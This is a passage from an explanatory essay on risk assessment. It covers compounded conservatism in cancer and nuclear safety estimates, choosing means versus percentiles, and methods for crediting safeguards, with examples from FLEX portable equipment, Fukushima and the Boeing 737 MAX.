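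The choice is less clear for a whole population. If a million people were exposed, the first chemical would cause about 100 cancers a year, while the second would have a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000. Some people would accept a higher average number of cancers to avoid the larger disaster. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very sceptical of this view, and argued that even if it is right, it doesn't justify exaggerating the risk. They also thought the concern hardly mattered for most environmental carcinogens, which cause a few scattered cases. It matters more for accidents that could kill thousands at once or make a region uninhabitable.

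Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that expected values are hard to use in practice because someone has to supply probabilities such as the 90 percent and the 10 percent. There was no objective scientific way to do this for steps such as extrapolating from mice to people, so the only option was to ask several experts for their opinions. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore described the full method as a long-range goal.

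### How pessimism compounds

Analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities, so exaggerations multiply too. If analysts double each of five factors, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which decision analysts tried only two alternatives for each of three factors and obtained a highest risk 35,000 times the lowest. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, gives "creeping safety" as another name for this compounding.

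In practice an analyst often enters the 95th percentile of each input, a value with a 5 percent chance of being too low. It is possible to work out how pessimistic the product is if the inputs are independent and lognormal with equal spread. The logarithm of each input then follows a normal bell curve with a standard deviation σ, and its 95th percentile is 1.645σ above the median. Multiplying *n* inputs means adding their logarithms, so the product of the 95th percentiles is *n* × 1.645σ above the overall median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√*n*, because high values of some inputs tend to offset low values of others. Measured in standard deviations, the product is therefore this far above the median:

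(*n* × 1.645σ) / (σ√*n*) = 1.645√*n*

σ cancels out, so the percentile depends only on the number of inputs, although the size of the exaggeration does depend on σ. In the table below, each input's 95th percentile is ten times its median, and the second and third columns are multiples of the overall median.

| Number of inputs | True 95th percentile | Product of the 95th percentiles | Percentile of that product | Chance that it is too low |
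| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 100 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 54 | 1,000 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 172 | 100,000 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

With five inputs, the analyst reports a figure about 580 times the true 95th percentile. Someone who compared only the percentiles, 99.99 and 95, might think the difference was small.

Critics of the EPA sometimes exaggerated the effect. They reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 0.05 chance of being too low, the final estimate has a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low, although one input that is far too low can outweigh four that are slightly too high. He gave the correct chance for three inputs as about 1 in 500, but he overstated the critics' error by comparing this with their figure for five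 inputs. Their method gives 1 in 8,000 for three.

The inputs may not be independent, either. An analyst who overlooks a route by which a chemical reaches people may underestimate both the dose and the number of people exposed. When errors are correlated like this, the product of the 95th percentiles is less extreme than the table suggests. If all the inputs rise and fall together perfectly, that product is the 95th percentile of the overall risk.

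Nuclear safety analyses have the same problem because they use formulas like the Department of Energy's product of five factors. In *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, Jamali (2015) calculated the risk and consequences of an accident at a fictitious facility, using lognormal inputs. Setting every input to its upper bound gave results far above the calculated 95th percentiles. Jamali found that the gap often grows faster than expert analysts would guess, and that the results depended little on the exact shape of the distributions.

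### Why a mean already reflects uncertainty

Jamali proposes using the mean of each uncertain input instead of an upper bound. For a skewed distribution, the mean is still a fairly cautious choice. In the NRC's example of a plant with a median CDF of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and a 95th percentile ten times higher, the mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ is at the 76th percentile, so by the analysts' own estimate there is about a three in four chance that the true frequency is lower.

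The possible errors are lopsided: the true frequency can't be more than 10⁻⁵ below the median, but it could be 10⁻⁴ or more above it. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power σ²/2, and it is σ/2 standard deviations above the median. Here σ is 1.40, so the multiplier is 2.7 and the mean is 0.70 standard deviations up. The same formulas give the results for other degrees of uncertainty:

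| 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median | Percentile of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 | 63rd |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd |
| 224 | 224 | 95th |

As uncertainty grows, the mean moves to a higher percentile of the distribution, even if no one adds a safety margin. At levels of uncertainty beyond the last row of the table, it exceeds the 95th percentile. In Finkel's example with three very uncertain factors, the mean risk is much larger than the 95th percentile of the total (about four times, by the formulas above). A regulator who used that percentile would probably overestimate the risk but would still assume less harm than the mean.

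This makes the mean sensitive to the top of the distribution, which analysts know least about. If they put the 95th percentile at 10 times the median when it should be 30 times, the mean will be about a third of what it should be, even if the median is right. A mean also leaves out anything the analysts didn't consider, including the possibility that the whole model is wrong, which Bishop and colleagues count separately.

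### Whether the estimates are really too high

Finkel's main reply to the critics was that estimates of cancer risk were less pessimistic than they looked. The EPA chose the most sensitive animal, but it usually had only four groups to choose from: male and female rats and mice. Humans could easily be more sensitive than any of them.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. Analysts normally assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose, which many people considered the most pessimistic plausible choice. But for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a straight line from the high-dose experiments gave a potency nine times lower than a line from the low-dose ones, because animals' ability to convert the chemical into its harmful form levels off at high doses. Assessments also treated everybody as equally susceptible to cancer, although Finkel had estimated that 5 percent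 of people might be at least 25 times more susceptible than average. Until shortly before he wrote, most analysts had also ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing the vapour of contaminated water in the shower.

Finkel therefore thought that pessimism in some steps might compensate for what analysts left out of others. If reformers corrected only the pessimistic steps, the total could become less accurate. This is a reasonable warning about piecemeal reform but a weak defence of the existing estimates, because the two kinds of error would be the same size only by coincidence. Finkel himself found it intellectually unsatisfying to reach the right answer through a series of wrong ones.

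His criticism of some of the proposed "best estimates" was stronger. One critic had compared two animal experiments that were identical except for a single extra tumour. The most likely value for the added cancer risk at a low dose was about 1 in 1.7 million in one experiment and 1 in 10,000 in the other, a factor of 174, while the upper estimates differed by only 25 percent. This is an argument against using the most likely value when data are scarce, but not against using the expected value. Nichols and Zeckhauser had themselves warned that the most likely value could be very unstable.

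A best estimate can also hide what analysts don't know. In 1987 the EPA lowered its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It used a new model of how the body processes the chemical and entered a single best value for each of the model's 46 biological parameters. Two government scientists then gave every parameter a plausible range and ran the model 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of their results was higher than the EPA's original estimate. The new model was more detailed and may well have been better, but it didn't justify much confidence that the risk was lower.

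The most direct test of whether the estimates were too high was a comparison by Allen, Crump and Shipp. They checked how well animal experiments, analysed in the standard way, predicted the danger to people from 23 substances with data on human cancers. On average the predictions were about right, with large errors in both directions. Finkel expected the critics to reply that this sample excludes every chemical that causes cancer in rodents but has never been shown to do so in people. Analysts are most likely to have exaggerated the risks of those chemicals, so the comparison can't settle the question. But it does make it hard to argue that the standard method always gives answers that are far too high.

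Critics also tended to overlook exaggerated estimates of what safety rules would cost. In 1974 an industry study predicted that a proposed limit on vinyl chloride in workplaces would force makers of PVC plastic to raise prices by about 80 percent or shut down. By the following April, the major producers expected a price rise of about 5 percent, and by late 1976 sales were booming. If regulators compare a realistic estimate of risk with an inflated estimate of cost, they will protect people too little.

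### Caution in the total instead of every input

British nuclear operators have tried to find a middle position. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) recommends best estimates for PRA. For *design basis analysis*, which tests whether a facility's safeguards can cope with a specified set of faults, it recommends that the overall result be conservative but does not require every input to be.

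The guide allows pessimistic assumptions that save work. For example, if a site stores many sealed radioactive sources, analysts can assume that each is as radioactive as the strongest one. If the result is acceptable, they don't need a separate calculation for each source. Even committed advocates of realistic assessment accept bounds of this kind for screening out minor risks. Problems arise when the result is unacceptable and people start basing design decisions on it.

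One of the guide's examples concerns a store of radioactive packages that produce heat. Specialists were asked whether the packages would release material if the ventilation failed, and after four weeks they reported that they couldn't rule it out. Safety analysts assumed that a release would happen, and several weeks later concluded that the store needed another fan, a separate generator, strict rules for operators and an emergency procedure that staff would practise every year. The specialists were consulted again only after this. They had ignored heat conduction and assumed that nobody would restore the ventilation. A more detailed analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

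Unnecessary precautions can also be dangerous. Safety equipment needs inspection and repair, and maintenance workers may receive a radiation dose each time. Operators may delay dismantling an old facility because the safety requirements are complicated, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. In both cases, pessimism about accidents increases risks that the accident analysis doesn't count.

To limit compounding, the UK Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. The idea comes from Jamali's 2014 bulletin for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which found that using bounding values for one or two inputs and means for nearly all the others gives a result comparable to the true 95th percentile. For five independent inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median, the Forum's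 rule gives about 1.5 times the true 95th percentile. If each input's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the rule gives about 11 times the true 95th percentile. That is still quite pessimistic, but setting all five inputs at their 95th percentiles would give 580 times the true value.

American overseers have been warier of relaxing individual inputs. In a letter about fires at nuclear facilities, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2008) called it inappropriate to use median values for the amount of material that becomes airborne and inhalable. It would accept less conservative values in some circumstances, such as when controls ensured that the fire stayed below a certain temperature and that flames couldn't reach the material directly. In an earlier letter, the board had acknowledged that unrealistic conservatism can undermine the choice of safety controls. Its objection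 to medians applies less strongly to Jamali's proposal, because the mean of a skewed distribution can be several times its median.

Some distributions are so skewed that even the mean and the 95th percentile must be used with care. The British guide describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (a measure of how fast the atoms decay). The 99th percentile is 3.4, but the most active consignment so far is 29, nearly a hundred times the average. A facility designed for the average would leave workers exposed to the worst containers, but it would be expensive to design for the maximum. The guide suggests treating the top 1 percent as a separate case, with extra safeguards if operators can identify those containers in advance.

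The guide's advice on doses just above a regulatory threshold is less convincing. It encourages analysts to look intensively for excessive pessimism they can remove, because getting below the threshold makes the rest of the assessment much easier. It does require them to keep enough pessimism to cover the uncertainty. But analysts who look for pessimistic errors only when the dose is above the threshold will find those errors and miss optimistic ones. They could avoid this by checking for both kinds of error before they calculate the dose.

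### Who should choose how cautious to be

Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can investigate whether cancer estimates are too high on average, as Allen, Crump and Shipp did, or compare predicted costs with actual ones. They can also check whether regulators spend more per life saved on poorly understood risks. Once people agree on the distributions, they can calculate the effect of compounding, and Finkel and his opponents disagreed more about how large it is than about whether it exists.

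Data cannot show how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Finkel argued that summarising an uncertain risk in one number always involves a judgement about this. Using the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, since 0.95 is 19 times 0.05, while using the median treats the two as equally bad. The mean makes sense to someone who thinks that the harm from an error grows with its size, but even the mean may be too low if underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it by the same amount. An analyst who replaces a pessimistic estimate with a "realistic" one is therefore still making a value judgement, though a different one.

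Nichols and Zeckhauser would reply that this is a reason to let accountable officials make the judgement. When analysts choose pessimistic inputs, they make a policy decision that voters can't see and officials may not know about. Officials who learn that the numbers are inflated may also start to discount them by guesswork. Finkel agreed that analysts should ideally keep policy judgements out of their estimates, but he saw no workable way to separate analysis from policy completely. He proposed giving officials the whole probability distribution and letting them choose how cautious to be.

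Nichols and Zeckhauser still disagreed with Finkel about what to do when scientists have rival theories. If one theory implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and an equally plausible one implies no risk at all, Nichols and Zeckhauser would use the average, 1 in 200,000. Finkel objected that this figure is wrong under both theories, and that half a chance of winning a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf. He also worried that an interested party could lower the official risk just by proposing a reassuring theory. In 1987 the EPA proposed cutting its estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of 17, on the grounds that the new estimate was near the middle of a range between two theories. The average does give the right probability to act on for a person who will either get cancer or not, so Nichols and Zeckhauser have the stronger argument about a single decision. Finkel's concern about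 manipulation is about who decides how much weight each theory gets.

The NRC had to settle the matter when it wrote its guidelines for changes to reactors. Its staff discussed judging plants by two numbers, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, and eventually chose the mean alone. For the plant in the NRC's example, the 90th percentile is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, more than twice the mean, so a second test could have been considerably stricter. Because the staff chose one measure for every plant and published it, people outside the agency could see and challenge the level of caution.

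## Methods for handling mitigations that were given no credit

An official who sees a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year can't tell whether the analysts left out a dozen safeguards or none. Analysts can deal with omitted safeguards in several ways, from listing them, which takes an afternoon, to collecting years of test data. The quicker methods are often enough for a decision, and they show when the slower ones are worth using.

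### Listing what the analysis leaves out

The list gives each uncredited mitigation and the reason for leaving it out. In the invented plant with serious failures at 10⁻⁴ per year, it might look like this:

| Mitigation | Probability of failure, if credited | Reason for giving no credit | Evidence that could justify credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 0.3 | Few records of repairs in accident conditions | Repair times from similar plants, compared with the time available |
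| Surviving equipment | 0.2 | Nobody has tested it in severe heat | Tests at the expected temperature |
| Outside response | 0.5 | No agreement with the responders | A signed agreement and timed drills |

A list of mitigations given no credit should state the reason for each, because the event tree doesn't show it. Analysts enter a failure probability of 1 both for a pump that flooding would certainly disable and for one that nobody has had time to study, but new evidence could change only the second figure. The list should also note whether a mitigation could do harm, as venting could at Grand Gulf.

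### Running the analysis with and without each mitigation

In a sensitivity run, analysts change one assumption and recalculate. They can start with no credit and add one mitigation, or start with full credit and remove one. For the invented plant, assuming that the three mitigations fail independently, the results per year are:

| Mitigation | Frequency if it is the only one credited (10⁻⁴ with none) | Frequency if it is the only one not credited (3 × 10⁻⁶ with all three) |
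| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Surviving equipment | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside response | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The usefulness of these runs depends on the regulator's limit. If the regulator accepts anything below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the plant passes with no credit, so nobody needs to debate credit for repair crews. If the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, credit for surviving equipment is enough by itself, so heat tests are the best use of money. If the limit is 10⁻⁶, the plant fails even with full credit, so the operator has to change the plant.

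Runs with and without credit also help analysts compare improvements. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016), in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, warn against "game over" modelling, such as assuming that any flood above a certain height damages the core. Such modelling overstates the benefit of a higher flood wall relative to watertight doors, earlier warnings or ways to restore flooded equipment.

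Suppose that floods overtop a plant's wall once in 10,000 years. A higher wall would halve that frequency, while better doors would prevent core damage in 80 percent of the floods. An analyst who assumes that every such flood damages the core calculates a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year with the higher wall and 10⁻⁴ with the doors, so the doors look useless. If the analyst credits the doors, the frequency with them falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and they are the better purchase.

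### Refining only the scenarios that matter

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRAs, supports the common practice of keeping pessimistic assumptions in minor scenarios and refining only the scenarios that could change the decision.

For example, a no-credit analysis might give a total of 10⁻⁴ per year, with 7 × 10⁻⁵ from one scenario, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ from another and 5 × 10⁻⁶ from fifty minor ones together. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If evidence supports a tenfold reduction in the largest scenario and a fivefold reduction in the next, the total falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the plant meets the limit without any analysis of mitigations for the other fifty. Those fifty now make up almost 30 percent of the total, but they still get no credit for their mitigations, so an official shouldn't conclude from that share that they are an important part of the real risk.

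Screening is dangerous when analysts drop a scenario because it seems unlikely, without any calculation. Siu and colleagues say that PRA specialists generally discounted external floods before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Analysts who focus on the most extreme floods can also overlook milder ones. At Onagawa, another Japanese plant, the 2011 tsunami stayed below the level of the site but surged past a barrier and caused significant flooding. Inspections that the NRC required at American plants after Fukushima showed that floods well below the design level could add significant risk if seals failed or water entered by a route that nobody had analysed.

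### Tests for a layer of protection

The chemical industry often grants credit by applying a few tests to each safeguard. In *layers of protection analysis*, analysts take one cause and one consequence, such as a cooling failure that bursts a vessel. They estimate how often the cause occurs, then multiply by the failure probability of each safeguard that qualifies. The probabilities are usually rounded to powers of ten. To qualify, a safeguard must be:

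- *effective*, so that it prevents the consequence if it works, which means acting quickly enough and having enough capacity;
- *independent* of the cause and of the other credited safeguards;
- *auditable*, so that inspections, tests or records can confirm the claimed reliability.

A safeguard that fails any of these criteria gets no credit. Suppose cooling fails once every ten years and the company will tolerate the vessel bursting at most once every 100,000 years.

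| Safeguard | Claimed probability of failure | Result of the tests | Probability used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator responds to a temperature alarm | 0.1 | Not independent: the alarm and the automatic shutdown share a sensor | 1 |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.01 | Qualifies | 0.01 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Qualifies | 0.01 |
| Fire brigade | 0.1 | Not effective: it arrives after the vessel has burst | 1 |

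With all four safeguards, the calculated frequency would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁷ per year. With only the two that qualify, it is 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. Unlike the EPA's worst-case rule, the method can give credit to pumps, valves and people. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether two safeguards are independent. A shared sensor is easy to find on a diagram, but it is harder to spot that a maintenance team could make the same mistake on the shutdown system and the relief valve.

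### Evidence for portable equipment after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters beyond those they were designed to withstand. The industry proposed Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies, or FLEX, which combine protected, installed equipment with portable generators and pumps. Plants can bring in more equipment from elsewhere if needed.

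Plants often did not have to include this equipment in their PRAs. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, noted that many wanted to because they could then take credit for the additional margin of safety. To do so, they had to quantify how often crews would fail to set the equipment up and how often the equipment itself would fail.

Industry papers proposed a flat probability of 0.1 for human error. NRC staff rejected this in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) because neither analysis nor data supported it. In comments on industry guidance, the staff also wanted the guidance to make clear that qualitative arguments could not replace quantitative ones. The NRC later applied a method for estimating human error to crews using portable equipment outside the control room.

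Reactor operators pooled their test records for the equipment itself. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) reports that 99 plants recorded 794 problems between starting their programmes and about 2019. The analysts removed duplicates, minor faults and other events that wouldn't have stopped a machine from doing its job, which left 192 failures.

| Portable equipment | Machines | Failures to start / attempts | Estimated chance of failing to start | Failures while running / hours run | Estimated failures per hour |
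| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diesel generators | 180 | 67 / 1,549 | 4.4% | 9 / 937 | 0.010 |
| Turbine generators | 20 | 7 / 226 | 3.3% | 2 / 134 | 0.019 |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 256 | 75 / 2,236 | 3.4% | 16 / 1,065 | 0.015 |
| Motor-driven pumps | 76 | 3 / 475 | 0.7% | 3 / 224 | 0.016 |
| Air compressors | 54 | 6 / 263 | 2.5% | 4 / 160 | 0.028 |

Most of the estimates come from a standard formula for small samples, which adds half a failure to the count. For failures to start, it also adds one to the number of attempts, so the estimate for diesel generators is 67.5 / 1,550, or 4.4 percent. These additions barely change that estimate, but a machine with no failures in 20 attempts would get 0.5 / 21, or 2.4 percent, instead of zero.

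After a disaster, a generator may have to run for a day. If the hourly failure rate stays constant and nobody repairs the machine, the chance that it starts and then runs for 24 hours is 0.956 × *e*^(−0.0103 × 24), or about 75 percent. But the generators ran for only about 36 minutes per start on average in the tests, so these records can't confirm that the rate stays constant over 24 hours.

The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) listed problems with a draft of the final report. The draft didn't explicitly define failure. It counted some generators as starting successfully because workers had charging cables nearby, but it wasn't clear that plant procedures required the cables to be there. The auditors also asked whether some "tests" had been checklists completed without starting the machine, and whether the engines had been carrying a load. The load matters because an engine that runs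 well while idling may overheat when it has to power something.

Degonish's final version defined failure and removed double-counted tests, but most of the diesel generators were still run without a load. The analysts found at most one failure that might have been due to loading, and concluded that such failures were unimportant. This evidence is weak because tests without a load are unlikely to reveal loading failures. The analysts also made pessimistic choices, such as keeping failures from the first months of each programme, when new equipment often has faults that workers soon fix. Another was to give no credit for recovery, even when a crew could have fixed a battery in under 15 minutes by following a written procedure.

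Industry averages also hide large differences between sites. At one site, diesel generators failed to start 8 times in 28 attempts, while at another they never failed in 104. A standard statistical test strongly rejected a single failure rate for all sites. The analysts considered the test unreliable with so few failures per site, and combined the data after a different test found no problem. Anyone assessing a plant with a poor record should therefore be wary of using the average.

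Analysts could not simply assume that portable machines are as reliable as permanently installed ones. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, compared the draft figures for portable equipment with those for similar installed equipment. Portable diesel generators were about three times as likely to fail to start and five times as likely to fail while running. For some motor-driven pumps, the rate of failure while running was 80 times as high.

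The NRC told plants in a May 2022 memo not to use the failure rates of installed equipment for portable equipment. The memo updated the agency's assessment of NEI 16-06, the industry's guide to taking credit for portable equipment. The operator of Nine Mile Point Unit 1, in New York, had doubled the installed-equipment rates. NRC reviewers replied that the final industry rates for failure to start were 10 to 16 times those for installed equipment, so a factor of two seemed too low. The operator also argued that uncertainty about these rates had little effect on its results, which a sensitivity run can check.

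The NRC's *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning Treatment of FLEX* (2020) explains that the agency counts portable equipment when it considers licence changes or judges problems such as a broken emergency generator, and that this has sometimes led to a less serious colour rating. But once the equipment has lowered a plant's estimated risk, failing to maintain it raises that estimate again. The industry's trade association complained that a new inspection procedure would discourage plants from using the equipment more widely. The NRC disagreed, though it had changed the draft so that a partial loss of the equipment's function is rated green. A total loss that isn't initially rated green requires a calculation.

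Analysts can give credit to one mitigation and refuse it to another in the same scenario. In an NRC study of severe storms, the analysts assumed that damage to the lines and switchyard would prevent anyone from restoring offsite power for 24 hours, but they gave credit for portable equipment. This is more informative than assuming that no mitigation works.

### How much unknown dependence can matter

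Accurate failure rates for individual safeguards don't show how often the safeguards fail together. The joint probability of 0.03 for the invented plant assumes that the three failures are independent. If analysts know nothing about how the failures are related, the *Fréchet bounds* give the full range of values the joint probability could take.

The upper bound follows from the fact that all three can't fail more often than the most reliable one fails by itself. Surviving equipment fails with probability 0.2, so:

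P(all three fail) ≤ min(0.3, 0.2, 0.5) = 0.2

The lower bound depends on whether the failures can avoid overlapping. For three events it is:

P(all three fail) ≥ max(0, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 2) = 0

The lower bound is zero here because it is possible that at least one mitigation always works. If serious failures occur at 10⁻⁴ per year, the frequency of the severe outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The top of this range is nearly seven times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ obtained by assuming independence, but only a fifth of the no-credit figure of 10⁻⁴.

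The upper bound equals the result of giving credit only to surviving equipment. This explains why layers of protection analysis can safely count just the best safeguard in a group that might fail together. In the chemical example, the alarm and the shutdown shared a sensor, but however their failures are related, they can't fail together more often than the shutdown fails. Adding safeguards to such a group lowers the bound only if one of them is more reliable than the best so far.

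Partial knowledge of how the failures depend on each other narrows the range. If analysts can show that whatever disables the plant's crew and equipment doesn't affect the outside responders, the upper bound falls to 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the frequency to 10⁻⁵. The bounds still depend on the individual probabilities being correct. If an earthquake that causes the serious failure also wrecks the equipment half the time, 0.2 was the wrong failure probability for the equipment.

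### Common-cause models

The joint probability of failure reaches the Fréchet upper bound only if repair and outside response fail every time the equipment does, which is rarely plausible. Common-cause models give an estimate between that bound and the value that assumes independence.

A simple model adds a shared shock, such as an earthquake, that defeats all three mitigations with probability *c*. In the remaining cases they fail independently, at rates that keep the overall probabilities at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The joint probability is then:

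P(all three fail) = *c* + (0.3 − *c*)(0.2 − *c*)(0.5 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)²

| Chance of a shared shock, *c* | Probability that all three fail | Severe outcomes per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.030 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even a 5 percent chance of a shared shock more than doubles the result. Making any one mitigation more reliable then helps much less than it would if the mitigations failed independently, because the shock causes most of the joint failures.

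For two identical machines, engineers often use a *beta factor*, the share of each machine's failures that also disable the other. Suppose a plant has two portable diesel generators and needs one. Each fails to start 4.35 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.19 percent of the time. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.0435 + (0.9 × 0.0435)², or 0.59 percent, about three times as high. The Fréchet upper bound is 4.35 percent, which is the probability if the generators always fail together and the second adds no protection.

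The 0.1 is invented, and real values are hard to find for new equipment. The NRC's auditors pointed out that the industry's draft contained no common-cause analysis, and the final report left it for a later update. This gap is serious because a plant buys spare machines to replace ones that fail, and a common cause can disable both.

Where data are poor, regulators can put the burden of proof on the plant's operator. The NRC's *Description of Common Cause Failure Treatment* (2017) concerns operators who want to keep a plant running for longer than usual while a safety component is out of service. Unless there is high confidence that the same fault couldn't affect the component's backup, the operator has to account for an increased chance that both fail. One accepted way is to adjust the risk calculation. An operator who doesn't use an accepted method has to keep to the ordinary time limit.

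The Fukushima accident involved several kinds of dependence that a model would have to cover. The tsunami flooded redundant generators together, so having more than one was little help. Siu and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that weak protection against common-cause failure contributed to the accident. Recovery also depended on events elsewhere on the site. Vehicles with mobile power supplies began to arrive about six hours after the plant lost power, but the first one didn't start supplying a system in Unit 2 until the following afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and its connections.

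An analyst who studied Unit 2 alone could have given credit for mobile power, with a realistic delay, and still missed the explosion at the neighboring unit. The evacuation also affected the plant, because operators delayed venting while people were still leaving the area. Level 1, 2 and 3 studies would usually miss this effect too, because they usually pass results in only one direction, from the plant to the public.

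### Assumed pilot response on the Boeing 737 MAX

Analysts can also credit a mitigation by assigning a less severe category to a failure, in which case the credit does not appear as a failure probability. This happened with MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because its larger engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air could trigger it, so one faulty sensor was enough.

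According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The class determined how strict the safety requirements were for the systems that supported MCAS.

In assigning that class, Boeing assumed, as US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counteract it immediately and, if it continued, follow a procedure that included switching off the electric motor. If Boeing had given no credit for the pilots' response, the class would presumably have been catastrophic, because repeated nose-down commands can send an aircraft into the ground.

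Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the tail surface and its direct effects, such as heavier controls. It left out the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the control column. The cause of the emergency therefore also made the pilots less likely to diagnose it quickly. The independence test in layers of protection analysis is meant to find this kind of connection.

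On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew faced this combination, switched off the motor after several nose-down movements and continued the flight, trimming manually. The next day another crew in the same aircraft countered more than 20 nose-down movements before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the switches to turn off the motor, but the aircraft remained out of balance. The switches were later back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Pilots could mitigate the failure, but their response was slower and much less dependable than the assessment assumed.

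The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time considering all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Where pilots might respond differently, it wanted manufacturers to change the design, procedures or training. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions before certification, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

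## Decisions in which uncredited mitigations still matter

A plant may meet its regulator's limit without any credit for repair, surviving equipment or outside help. Someone must still decide whether to maintain, improve or abandon these mitigations. A no-credit estimate is a poor guide to those decisions, even if it is a true upper bound on the plant's total risk.

### Losing a safeguard that had no credit

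Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to save money by removing the equipment that could survive an accident. As before, repair, surviving equipment and outside response fail with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the analysts credit none of these mitigations, they estimate the frequency of severe outcomes at 10⁻⁴ per year with or without the equipment, so removing it appears to add no risk. If they credit all three, removing the equipment raises the estimate fivefold, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

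If the mitigations fail independently, the increase is the frequency of serious failures, times the failure probabilities of the *other* mitigations, times the probability that the removed one would have worked:

10⁻⁴ × 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year

Setting the equipment's failure probability to 1 makes the last factor zero, whatever the other numbers are. Setting the other two probabilities to 1 has the opposite effect.

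| Credit given to | Before removal | After removal | Apparent increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Repair and outside response | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| All three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Surviving equipment only | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

If a risk assessment underrates a safeguard, it underestimates how much the risk would rise without that safeguard. Underrating the other safeguards has the opposite effect. An assessment can therefore be conservative about the total risk and still overestimate or underestimate how much a change would affect it.

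The error can also build up. If the operator later ends the agreement with outside responders, the true frequency rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and if the repair crew is also lost, it rises to 10⁻⁴. The no-credit estimate stays at 10⁻⁴, so it is still a valid upper bound but does not reflect the increase in risk.

The no-credit total is an upper bound on the increase, because if the frequency after the change can't exceed 10⁻⁴, the increase can't either. This bound is enough for a regulator who would tolerate an increase of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but not for one who would tolerate only 10⁻⁵.

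### A reference plant with newer equipment

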